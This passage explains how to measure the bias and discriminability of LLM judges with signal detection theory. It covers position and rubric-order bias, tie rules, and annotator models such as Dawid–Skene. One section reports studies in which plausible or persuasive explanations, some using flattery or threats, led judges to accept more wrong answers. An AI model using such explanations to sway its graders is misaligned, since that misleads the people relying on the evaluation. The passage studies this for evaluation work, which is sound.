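These explanations don't prove that the model had a stable preference for the sound design. The two texts are nearly identical, so almost any explanation will discuss the one detail that differs. Some models criticised a detail in one order and defended it in the other, so they noticed the difference but evaluated it differently depending on the order. Calling that a tie is still misleading, because it suggests that there was nothing to find. The key also has some errors, since human reviewers' verdicts imply that about 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential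 flaw.

Stronger models lose less. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs and in 86% to 88% of single presentations, so counting flipped verdicts as ties would turn somewhat under a fifth of their pairs into ties. Scoring each design separately avoids order effects, but every model tested was 4 to 19 points less accurate that way.

### Ties that the judge declares

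A judge that is allowed to answer "tie" can miss real differences even when its verdict doesn't flip. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three meanings of a tie. If the answers have the same content, the tie is correct. If people can't agree on a winner either, it may reflect genuine uncertainty. If people agree that one answer is better, the tie is a loss of resolution, meaning the test no longer registers a difference it was supposed to measure.

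Their study began with a different bias, which was that judges often preferred an answer that displayed sources even when the sources added nothing. The researchers wrote increasingly strict instructions to ignore such features, then tested them on 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair were correct, but the answer that cited sources omitted or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The table gives the share of verdicts for the complete answer, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

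| Judge | Plain instruction | Ignore citation format | Correctness first | Tie if the final answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The last column is a stress test and reveals little about the judges, since the instruction practically requires a tie. The "correctness first" column is more informative, because that instruction explicitly allowed the judge to use the completeness of the evidence to separate two correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declared ties on 42 of the 100 pairs, and the annotators had seen a tie in only about 5 of those 42. The commercial judges mostly stayed accurate under stricter prompts when one answer was clearly right and the other wrong, so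 testing only these easy pairs would not have revealed the loss.

The loss can be avoided. Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step procedure in which a model first reduces each answer to a record of its claims, reasoning steps and missing support, then compares the records. The complete answer won 96.5% to 100% of these comparisons. The procedure uses about four times as many tokens as a single call. The first step already notes what is missing, so much of the judging may happen there.

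Ties between separate scores can also hide differences that a direct comparison reveals. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score out of 100 in 3,662 pairs for which the reference labels had a winner. When asked to compare the same answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

### Testing judges on identical and equivalent answers

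An evaluator can test whether a judge reports differences that don't exist by showing it pairs for which a tie is correct. The simplest such pair is an answer and its exact copy. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between copies "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor in complete darkness. They tested three models, all of which could declare ties.

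Each of the three judges declared a tie in all 40 calls that compared two copies of the same ordinary answer. Llama-3.1-8B also received 80 calls in which both answers were blank, and it named a winner every time. Pooling the two kinds of call would give it a false-preference rate of 67%, although all of its false preferences came from the blank answers.

Usami and colleagues then used 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist items in different words. A preference on these pairs can be stable (the same answer wins in both orders), same-slot (the same position wins in both orders), or one-sided (an answer wins in one order and ties in the other). The overall rate of false preferences is calculated over single calls, so a one-sided pair contributes half as much as a stable or same-slot pair. The last column of the table comes from separate pairs in which one answer met one more item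 than the other.

| Judge | False preferences | Stable | Same-slot | One-sided | Tie in both orders | Better answer chosen when one item better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 94% |

Llama and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same rate of false preferences, but for different reasons. The tie rule would correct nearly all of Llama's, because they depend on the position of the answers. It would leave Qwen2.5-14B with 27 false winners out of 60, because presenting a pair in both orders does not remove a stable preference for something other than quality. But some of those 27 may be reasonable choices, since two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in how well they are written.

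The ties that the rule reports for Llama on equal pairs are correct, but they carry little information. When one answer was better by one item, Llama chose the better answer in 61% of calls. If it declared no ties and never chose the worse answer twice, it must have chosen the better answer twice in 22% of those pairs and the same slot twice in 78%. The rule would then report a tie for 78% of these unequal pairs, compared with 97% of the equal pairs.

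### The tie criterion

Usami and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false preferences fell from 25.8% to zero, but when the answers differed by one item, it chose the better one in 50% of calls, down from 94%, and called the rest ties.

In a model with two cut-offs, such as the indecision model, a single change could produce both results. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge declares a tie whenever the difference falls between k below zero and k above it, which makes k a tie criterion. A false-preference rate of 25.8% gives a k of 1.13, and a hit rate of 94% then gives an average difference of 2.7 for one item. Under the strict prompt, there were no false preferences in 120 calls. Adding half a false preference to avoid an infinite k gives a k of about 2.9, and the 50% hit rate then gives an average difference of 2.9 too. The judge's discriminability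 seems to have changed little, while the difference it required before naming a winner more than doubled.

This estimate is rough because a count of zero puts no upper limit on k, and the model does not account for the judge's position bias. Usami and colleagues also warn that their data cannot show that discriminability stayed the same.

A repeat of the comparison used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, each with a labelled better answer. Over 204 calls, Qwen2.5-32B with a neutral prompt made 168 right choices, 35 wrong choices and 1 tie. With a strict prompt it made 120 right choices, 16 wrong choices and 67 ties, and one reply was invalid. The strict prompt produced 19 fewer wrong choices but 48 fewer right ones. If the invalid reply counts as a tie, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 28% as bad as a wrong choice. With half a point for a tie, the neutral prompt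 scores 83% and the strict one 75%.

### Why passing the identical-answer test is not enough

In the RewardBench 2 study, Qwen2.5-32B named no winner in 102 calls with either prompt when it compared two copies of the same answer. But with the strict prompt, it chose the better answer 46% of the time in one presentation order and 72% in the other. Zhao and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie in all 1,600 comparisons of copies, but that the order affected their verdicts when only one of the answers displayed sources.

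One explanation, raised earlier for two of Gondara and colleagues' judges, is a bias too weak to produce a win between identical answers. Suppose the tie criterion k is 1 and the first slot has a bonus of 0.4. Two copies of an answer then differ by only 0.4, so the judge declares a tie in both orders and passes the test. If one answer is truly better by 0.8, it leads by 1.2 when it is first and wins, but leads by only 0.4 when it is second and ties. Without noise, the bias affects every true difference between 0.6 and 1.4, and it always appears as a one-sided verdict. Qwen2.5-32B's results on the checklist pairs, 21 one-sided and only 5 same-slot, are what a bias smaller than the tie criterion would produce.

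That cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B, which picked the same slot twice on 58 of 60 equal pairs. A bias that strong should also have made it pick winners between copies of ordinary text, so the other explanation raised earlier, that Llama recognised the copies, is probably right.

Equivalent answers are harder to recognise when they are worded differently, but for some tasks an evaluator can prove that they are equivalent. Usami and colleagues built 96 pairs of short, differently written programs and checked exhaustively that both programs in each pair gave the same output for every permitted input. Three newer models, with two prompts each, declared a tie on every pair in both orders. They also chose a correct program over a faulty one in most cases, so the ties did not come from a general tendency to declare ties. This is good evidence that a judge can avoid reporting false differences without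 missing real ones, although the programs came from only eight simple templates. Because a faulty program is plainly worse than a correct one, the study does not test whether order matters when one answer is only slightly better.

### What to report beside a tie rate

A tie rate should be reported with the rule that produced it, because a tie may be a verdict the judge gave or a label the evaluator put on two conflicting verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges kept their verdict when the order was swapped in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first slot twice in 15.0% and the second slot twice in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably had a winner in one order and a tie in the other. A single tie rate would combine these changed verdicts with the pairs on which the judge declared a tie both times.

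Evaluators should therefore count separately the pairs where the judge picks the same response in both orders, picks the first slot both times, picks the second slot both times, picks a winner in only one order, or declares a tie both times. Repeating a sample of calls in the same order then shows how many of the changes could be due to randomness. Evaluators who classify pairs by the most common of several replies, as Won and colleagues did, should compare the same-slot count with the count expected by chance. Won and colleagues also recommend treating an even split as uninterpretable until the evaluator has ruled out a judge that always picks the same letter, and reporting the access program and reasoning setting with every result.

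The evaluator still can't tell from the counts whether the ties were correct. Checking this requires pairs known to be equivalent and pairs with a known small difference, all in the same format as the real test. The evaluator can then use the tie rate on each set, and the accuracy in each order on the unequal pairs, to find how large a difference must be before the judge detects it reliably. Without such pairs, an evaluator can at least publish the original verdicts from both orders, along with the win rate both with ties counted as half a win and with ties left out.

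## How is leniency separated from discriminability when answers are judged one at a time?

When a judge sees one answer at a time, the analyst can't compare its verdicts across two presentation orders. To separate the judge's leniency from its discriminability, the analyst needs to test it on both good and bad answers whose quality is already known. Judge B from the first example rejects 90% of bad answers and accepts 60% of good ones, which gives it a d' of 1.53. A judge that rejects 90% of all answers, good or bad, has a d' of zero, but a test with only bad answers would give both judges the same result.

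Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers to science questions, each against a list of ten claims, and decide which claims the answer contained. Zhu had assembled the answers from known claims, so the answer key of present and absent claims had no labelling errors. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. If accepting a present claim is a hit, d' is about 4.3 and c about −0.9, so the judge discriminated very well but leaned strongly toward acceptance. These rates imply that 84 of its 85 errors were false acceptances. The estimates of d' and c are rough because there was only one false rejection. Three would have given a d' of 4.0 and a c of −0.7.

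Reliability statistics that need no labels can't replace this calculation. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the answer key, which contains no errors, so the value mostly reflects the answers rather than the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

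### Comparing judges at their default thresholds

Accept-or-reject verdicts give a single point on the ROC curve, while scores give a point for each threshold. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen et al.) recommends asking for scores, even from commercial models that return only their replies. Researchers can then set the threshold themselves and apply the same rule to every judge. However, a judge that uses few of the available scores gives few points. In this study, the number ranged from nine for Claude Haiku 4.5 to two for GLM-4.7-Flash.

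Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers edited the claims and recorded two rates. R is how often the judge changed its verdict after a meaning-changing edit, such as deleting a hedge. S is how often it kept its verdict after a harmless edit, such as reordering clauses. If meaning-changing edits are the targets, R is the hit rate and 1 − S is the false-alarm rate.

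Chen and colleagues prove by example that a judge with a higher R at its default threshold is not necessarily better. One judge in the example changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit, so it cannot tell them apart. The other does slightly better at every threshold. If the first has a loose default and the second a strict one, their R values can be 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the first look nine times as sensitive even though it is worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should compare whole curves, or compare R at the same S.

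Results from real judges can be misleading in the same way. In tests by Cai and colleagues on questions about images, Qwen3-VL-2B rejected 66.7% of wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5%. But Qwen also rejected 60.7% of right answers, while Gemini rejected only 9.5%. The value of d' was about 0.16 for Qwen and 1.60 for Gemini.

Judges held to the same minimum S can still have different criteria. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges at thresholds where S was at least 0.90, but S ranged from 0.906 to 0.979. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an R of 0.561 with an S of 0.917, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an R of 0.408 with an S of 0.968. The equal-spread formula gives a d' of 1.54 for Claude and 1.62 for Gemini, so Claude's higher R may reflect only a looser criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher R than GLM-4.7-Flash (0.245 against 0.168) but a lower d' (0.63 against 1.07). These values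 are approximate because the study had only 96 harmless edits, so a few verdicts can change a false-alarm rate considerably.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

Cai and colleagues tested whether a plausible explanation changes a judge's discriminability or its criterion. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of these questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen models that read both images and text then judged the answers. For each image, question and answer, the researchers varied only the accompanying explanation. The judges chose among four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which the researchers merged into rejection and acceptance.

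Three kinds of explanation supported the answer. A plain explanation justified it after the fact. A chain-of-thought explanation was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, and a persuasive explanation was that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats. The two controls were a vacuous explanation, which was generic text that would fit almost any image, and a mismatched explanation, which was the reasoning for a different question of the same type. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

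| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

With any of the three supporting explanations, the judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They also rejected fewer right answers. The negative changes in c mean that the judges shifted toward accepting answers. The judges were already lenient, with an average c of about −0.5 before they saw any explanation.

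The average d' showed no clear change, but it may still have risen or fallen substantially. Without explanations, the published rates imply an average d' of only about 0.6, and the 95% confidence interval for the change with plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The corresponding interval for c, from −0.50 to −0.29, excludes zero.

Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 right ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in its accuracy. For Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

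The extra acceptances matter more when an evaluator uses the judges to estimate a model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 47% of the questions correctly, but the judges accepted about 66% of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain ones. The explanations therefore made the judges overestimate the model's accuracy by more, although the judges' own accuracy hardly changed.

The explanations also reversed some confident verdicts. When a plausible explanation was added, a judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With a vacuous explanation it accepted 10%, so the change of prompt and ordinary inconsistency account for only part of the effect. Persuasive techniques added nothing on average, and across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in the explanations did not correlate with the drop in rejections.

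The controls suggest that judges respond to support for the particular answer, since generic text moved the criterion slightly the other way. The comparison is imperfect because human raters found the controls less readable, as well as less coherent, than the supporting explanations. The mismatched explanations also show why a test needs right answers as well as wrong ones. With only wrong answers, these explanations would have seemed to improve the judges by 32 points. But the judges' rejection rate for right answers rose by almost as much, and their discriminability barely changed.

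Cai and colleagues also tried 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves with 93% accuracy. Persuasive explanations lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to about 77%, so the judges could be misled even on questions they were able to answer. But this set contained no right answers to judge, so we can't tell whether the criterion or the discriminability changed.

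Unlike adding explanations, replacing the images with blank ones lowered d' in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition. The measure therefore does respond when a judge loses useful evidence.

### Two judges that did not become more lenient

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges whose criterion did not move toward acceptance. For Gemini, c rose by 0.11 to 0.12 with each kind of supporting explanation and by 0.11 with the vacuous explanation. Gemini became slightly stricter, by about the same amount, whether or not the explanation supported the answer.

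Luna's criterion also changed little, by +0.04 to +0.13, but its d' rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, 0.22 with chain-of-thought explanations and 0.36 with persuasive ones. Luna's d' was only about 0.17 without explanations, so it had a lot of room to improve. Vacuous text also raised it by 0.29, so useful content in the explanations can't account for the whole improvement. Plausible explanations could still mislead Luna, which accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without them on a separate set of questions about everyday scenes.

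Among the other twelve judges, the change in c with plain explanations ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash to −1.01 for Qwen3-VL-2B. An evaluator who wants to correct for the effect would therefore have to measure it for the judge they are using.

### Prompts and models

Instructions can change how readily a judge accepts an answer. Cai and colleagues added one sentence telling ten of their judges to be conservative about accepting answers. When persuasive explanations were present, the average rate at which these judges rejected wrong answers rose by a quarter. The change ranged from a 22.7-point increase for Gemma 3 12B to a 1-point decrease for InternVL3.5-8B.

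Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who measure leniency as the share of errors that are false acceptances, also varied the prompt. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one containing detailed instructions and examples. The long prompt made nine of the ten models stricter but had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing only the model altered leniency by 23 points on average and by as much as 56. Lower reasoning effort affected neither leniency nor accuracy.

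These percentages make the change in verdicts look larger than it was. The judges saw the reference answer and were right 96.5% of the time on average, so a typical judge made about 21 errors on the 600 answers. At that rate, the minimal prompt would produce about 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections. The long prompt would produce about 11 and 10, which is six fewer false acceptances and six more false rejections.

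If half of the answers were right, those counts would mean that c rose from −0.32 to −0.02 and d' fell from 3.8 to 3.6. A shift in c of roughly this size changed far more verdicts in JUPE, because the judges there had a much lower d'. When discriminability is high, few answers fall near the criterion, so moving it changes few verdicts.

Because most of the labels came from the judges' own majority verdict, the study could not detect leniency that nearly all of them shared.

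A prompt that asks for caution may also affect discriminability. Cacioli gave two language models liberal and conservative instructions before they answered factual questions. The conservative prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11 but lowered discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25, and led the models to refuse some questions. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt to make a judge stricter should therefore measure both rates again.

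### The order of the scores in a rubric

A rubric is a list of scores with a description of the work that deserves each one. Choosing a score from it resembles answering a multiple-choice question, so a judge can favour a position in the list even when it sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with five-point rubrics. Each score appeared in each position twice across ten orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

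On the SummEval summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first option in the rubric 11.5% of the time and the last option 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The bias appeared at every rubric length tested. In five of the six models, it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

A judge's preference for a position in the rubric can look like leniency or strictness. A judge that favours the last position will give too many high scores if the rubric runs from 1 to 5, and too many low scores if it runs from 5 to 1. A criterion estimated from one fixed order therefore reflects both the judge's standard for good work and its position preference. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem in JUPE by randomising the order of the four labels.

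The order of the rubric also affects which answer wins when an evaluator scores several and keeps the best. Xu and colleagues found that changing this order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over different orders reduces the bias, and random orders worked about as well as a perfectly balanced set. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and fluency.

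### An earlier model of leniency

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) proposed an early model of leniency in a paper that is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from the one by Shi and colleagues. Their judges compared answers to trivia questions with reference answers. The model assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise guesses, accepting with probability P<sub>+</sub>. This gives:

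H = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

F = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

P<sub>c</sub> is therefore H − F, and P<sub>+</sub> measures leniency. Most of the judges had a P<sub>+</sub> well above 0.5, so they usually accepted an answer when guessing.

This guessing model and signal detection theory can attribute the same errors to different causes. GPT-4 Turbo had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.87 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.69, while Llama 2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99. Under the guessing model, Llama was more lenient and much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These values imply that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 96% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, while Llama accepted 99.7% and 34%. The equal-spread formula gives a d' of about 3.1 for both, so signal detection theory attributes the whole difference to the criterion.

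The disagreement arises because the guessing model implies a straight ROC line with a slope of 1, while signal detection theory implies a curve. A single point fits either shape, so the analyst needs several points to tell which shape fits better.

### When good answers vary more than bad ones

With several points, the analyst can also check the assumption that the evidence for good and bad answers has the same spread. The analyst plots z(H) against z(F) for each threshold to make a z-ROC. If both distributions are bell curves, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation for bad answers divided by that for good ones. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and a slope below 1 means that good answers vary more in how good they look to the judge.

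To see where the slope comes from, let the evidence for bad answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the evidence for good answers have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1/s. With a criterion at t, z(F) is −t and z(H) is s(μ − t), so:

z(H) = sμ + s × z(F)

If s is 1, z(H) − z(F) equals μ at every criterion. Otherwise the difference changes with z(F), so the usual d' depends on the criterion even though it is meant to be independent of it. The table shows this for a judge with a μ of 2 and a slope of 0.6, alongside a second judge whose two distributions have equal spread. Both judges have an area under the ROC curve of 0.85.

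| Bad answers accepted | Good answers accepted, slope 0.6 | d', slope 0.6 | Good answers accepted, slope 1 | d', slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85% | 1.30 | 89% | 1.46 |
| 10% | 67% | 1.71 | 57% | 1.46 |
| 1% | 42% | 2.13 | 19% | 1.46 |

The first judge appears to discriminate better as it becomes stricter, although only its criterion has moved. A measure called d<sub>a</sub> removes this effect by using the slope:

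d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

This is the distance between the two means divided by the square root of the two distributions' average variance. It is 1.46 for the first judge at all three thresholds, and it equals d' when s is 1. Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F). That version is correct only if s is the spread for the target items divided by the spread for the others, but the same paper defines s as the inverse of that ratio.

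An analyst with several points on a roughly straight z-ROC can use d<sub>a</sub>. If the line bends, the area under the ROC curve is safer because it doesn't assume bell curves. With only one point, the slope is unknown, so comparisons of d' are safest between judges with similar false-alarm rates. Neither d<sub>a</sub> nor the area is enough to choose a judge that must be very strict. The two judges in the table have the same area, but when only 1% of bad answers may pass, one accepts more than twice as many good answers as the other.

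### Evidence of unequal spread in language models

Cacioli measured z-ROC slopes in the temperature study described earlier, which tested factual question answering, not judging. Its 168,000 trials covered seven temperatures and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Cacioli treated correct answers as the targets and used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer as the evidence. The reported slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. They were lower for the two models trained to follow instructions than for the one without that training.

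Cacioli suggests that models have learned some correct answers very well and others only barely, while wrong answers cluster in between. But the bell-curve model did not fit perfectly. For the model without instruction training, the fitted ratio of spreads was above 1 although the slope of the z-ROC was below 1, so the two estimates conflict on whether correct or wrong answers varied more.

The temperature results, in which both discriminability and the criterion changed, call for similar caution. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, but the models answered fewer questions correctly, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Raising the temperature changed the answers themselves as well as the probabilities used as evidence. Changing a judge's temperature does not change the answers it judges, so it may affect discriminability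 differently.

Judges may have similarly low slopes, since some good answers are obviously right and others are hard to verify. This matters for interpreting JUPE because Cai and colleagues calculated d' from one point per condition. If a judge has a slope of 0.6, moving c by −0.4 lowers the usual d' by 0.2 even when the underlying curves stay the same. The small average rise in d' that they found could then understate a real improvement in discriminability. If the slope is above 1, discriminability could have fallen despite the rise in d'. The judges used four labels, which provide three thresholds per condition, enough to estimate the slopes and check.

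## How can bias and discriminability be estimated for annotators when there is no answer key?

Open-ended answers often have verdicts from several annotators but no answer key, so researchers usually report how often the annotators agree. Like accuracy, agreement depends on both response bias and discriminability.

Suppose half the items are good, and two annotators behave like judges A and B, who had the same d' and opposite criteria. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among items of the same true quality, a mistake by one annotator makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Both accept 54% of the good items (0.9 × 0.6) and both reject 4% (0.1 × 0.4), so they agree on 58% of them. They also agree on 58% of the bad items, and their kappa is 0.23. Two annotators who both behave like judge A agree on 67% of items, with a kappa of 0.27. All four annotators discriminate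 equally well, and the second pair agrees more often only because both are lenient. Two annotators who accepted 95% of items at random would agree on about 90%, but their kappa would be zero.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. They studied errors in patients' medical records, but the method works for any items that several people have labeled.

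The model treats the true label of each item as unknown. It also has to estimate the share of items in each class and a confusion matrix for each annotator, which gives the probability of each response for each true label. The estimation alternates between two steps, which the documentation of a labelling library, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, sets out:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability that each item is good, given the verdicts on it. In the first round, majority votes can stand in for these probabilities.
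2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the error rates. An item with a 46% chance of being good counts as 0.46 of a good item and 0.54 of a bad one. An annotator's hit rate is the total "good" weight of the items they accepted, divided by the total "good" weight of all the items they saw.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this procedure, the EM algorithm, slow but sure.

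The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three annotators all behave like judge A, and two of them accept an item that the third rejects. Good items produce that pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and bad items with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. If half the items are good, this one has only a 46% chance of being good. The one rejection outweighs the two acceptances because lenient annotators like these often accept bad items but rarely reject good ones.

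For two classes, the estimated matrix contains everything needed for d' and c. One annotator's matrix might look like this:

| True quality | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% |
| Bad | 40% | 60% |

The "accepts" column gives H and F, so d' is 1.53 and c is −0.51, the same values as for judge A. For pairwise comparisons, the classes are "first answer better" and "second answer better". The same column then gives p1 and p2, and the two-order formulas apply. With three or more classes, an annotator may confuse some labels more than others, so no single d' describes the matrix.

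### Severity and discrimination in graded scores

Psychometricians have long had the same problem with essays, which several raters score without a key. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from the 1980s, gives each rater a severity. In a simple version, with θ for the quality of an answer, λ for the rater's severity and τ<sub>k</sub> for how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k:

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − λ − τ<sub>k</sub>

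A rater whose λ is 0.5 higher than another's has about 39% lower odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores, at every step. Raters must score some of the same answers, or be linked through other raters, because otherwise a severe rater looks the same as one who received poor answers. The model also assumes that all raters discriminate equally well, so the only sign of a rater who scores almost at random is that their scores fit the model badly.

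Lawrence DeCarlo's signal detection model for raters adds discrimination. Each answer belongs to an unknown true category t, numbered from 0. The rater sees a noisy value centered on d × t and compares it with a series of criteria, one between each pair of adjacent scores. With bell-curve noise:

P(score k or lower) = Φ(c<sub>k</sub> − d × t)

With two categories, this model is the Dawid–Skene model with d' and a criterion in place of the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. With five categories, it needs five parameters per rater (four criteria and d), while a full confusion matrix needs 20.

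The criteria can also reveal biases other than leniency, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. Suppose there are three categories and d is 2, so the values for poor, fair and good answers center on 0, 2 and 4. Unbiased criteria would lie at 1 and 3. A rater with criteria at 0.5 and 2.5 is lenient, and gives the top score to 31% of fair answers instead of 16%. A rater with criteria at 0 and 4 is neither lenient nor severe overall, but avoids the ends of the scale and gives the middle score to about half of the poor answers and half of the good ones.

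A second level of the model can link the true categories of several answers to the ability of the person who wrote them. DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, tested such a two-level model in simulations and applied it to data from several tests run by ETS, an American testing organization. This helps because ten ratings of one essay provide a lot of information about that essay but much less about its writer, just as ten judges' ratings of one AI answer provide much less information about the system than about the answer.

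Using a single d assumes that the rater separates every pair of adjacent categories equally well. But a rater might easily tell poor answers from fair ones and struggle to tell fair answers from good ones. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) relaxes this assumption and provides ways to test it.

### What the data must contain

Two annotators are not enough for the Dawid–Skene model. Their accept-or-reject verdicts can form four patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of good items. With three annotators, the data supply seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns.

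Covariance shows where the missing information comes from. This is how much more often two annotators both accept an item than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. If their errors are independent and a share π of the items is good, it equals:

π(1 − π) × (H<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>1</sub>) × (H<sub>2</sub> − F<sub>2</sub>)

The covariance is 29% − 22.75% = 6.25 points for the pair like judges A and B. It is also 6.25 points (48.5% − 42.25%) for the two like judge A, so the opposite criteria that lowered agreement don't affect it. However, a strong annotator paired with a weak one can produce the same covariance as two average ones. A third annotator makes it possible to distinguish these cases. Multiplying the covariance of annotators 1 and 2 by that of 1 and 3, and dividing by that of 2 and 3, gives π(1 − π)(H<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>1</sub>)², which doesn't depend on the other two annotators.

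With only three annotators, no data are left to test whether their errors were independent. A fourth annotator gives 15 numbers for estimating nine unknowns, which leaves enough data to partly check that assumption.

Even then, the names of the two classes are arbitrary. The model fits the data equally well if "good" and "bad" are swapped throughout, which reverses the sign of every d' but leaves every c the same. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority votes. This works if most judges are better than chance.

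Similarly, the Rasch model can estimate raters' severity only relative to one another, because adding one to every answer's quality and to every rater's severity changes none of its predictions. To determine whether a whole group is too lenient, the analyst needs an anchor, such as some answers of known quality or a rater whose standard is correct by definition.

### When a common bias looks like truth

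Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose several judges each accept 95% of fluent answers and 5% of clumsy ones, whether or not the answers are correct. Suppose also that half the answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. Each judge then accepts 77% of correct answers and 41% of wrong ones, so the true d' is 0.97 and the true c is −0.26.

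Without a key, the Dawid–Skene model will separate the fluent answers from the clumsy ones, not the good from the bad. It will estimate that 60% of the answers are good and that every judge has a d' of 3.29 and no bias. The model will fit perfectly because the judges' verdicts are independent once fluency is fixed. Adding a fourth judge, or more, of the same kind would make the wrong estimates more precise without exposing the problem. Known labels for a sample of the answers would show that the estimates are wrong.

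Position bias can cause the same mistake. If every judge sees a pair in the same order and most favor the first slot, the answer in that slot looks like the better one. Randomizing the order separately for each judge prevents this, because a preference for the first slot then no longer favors the same answer for every judge.

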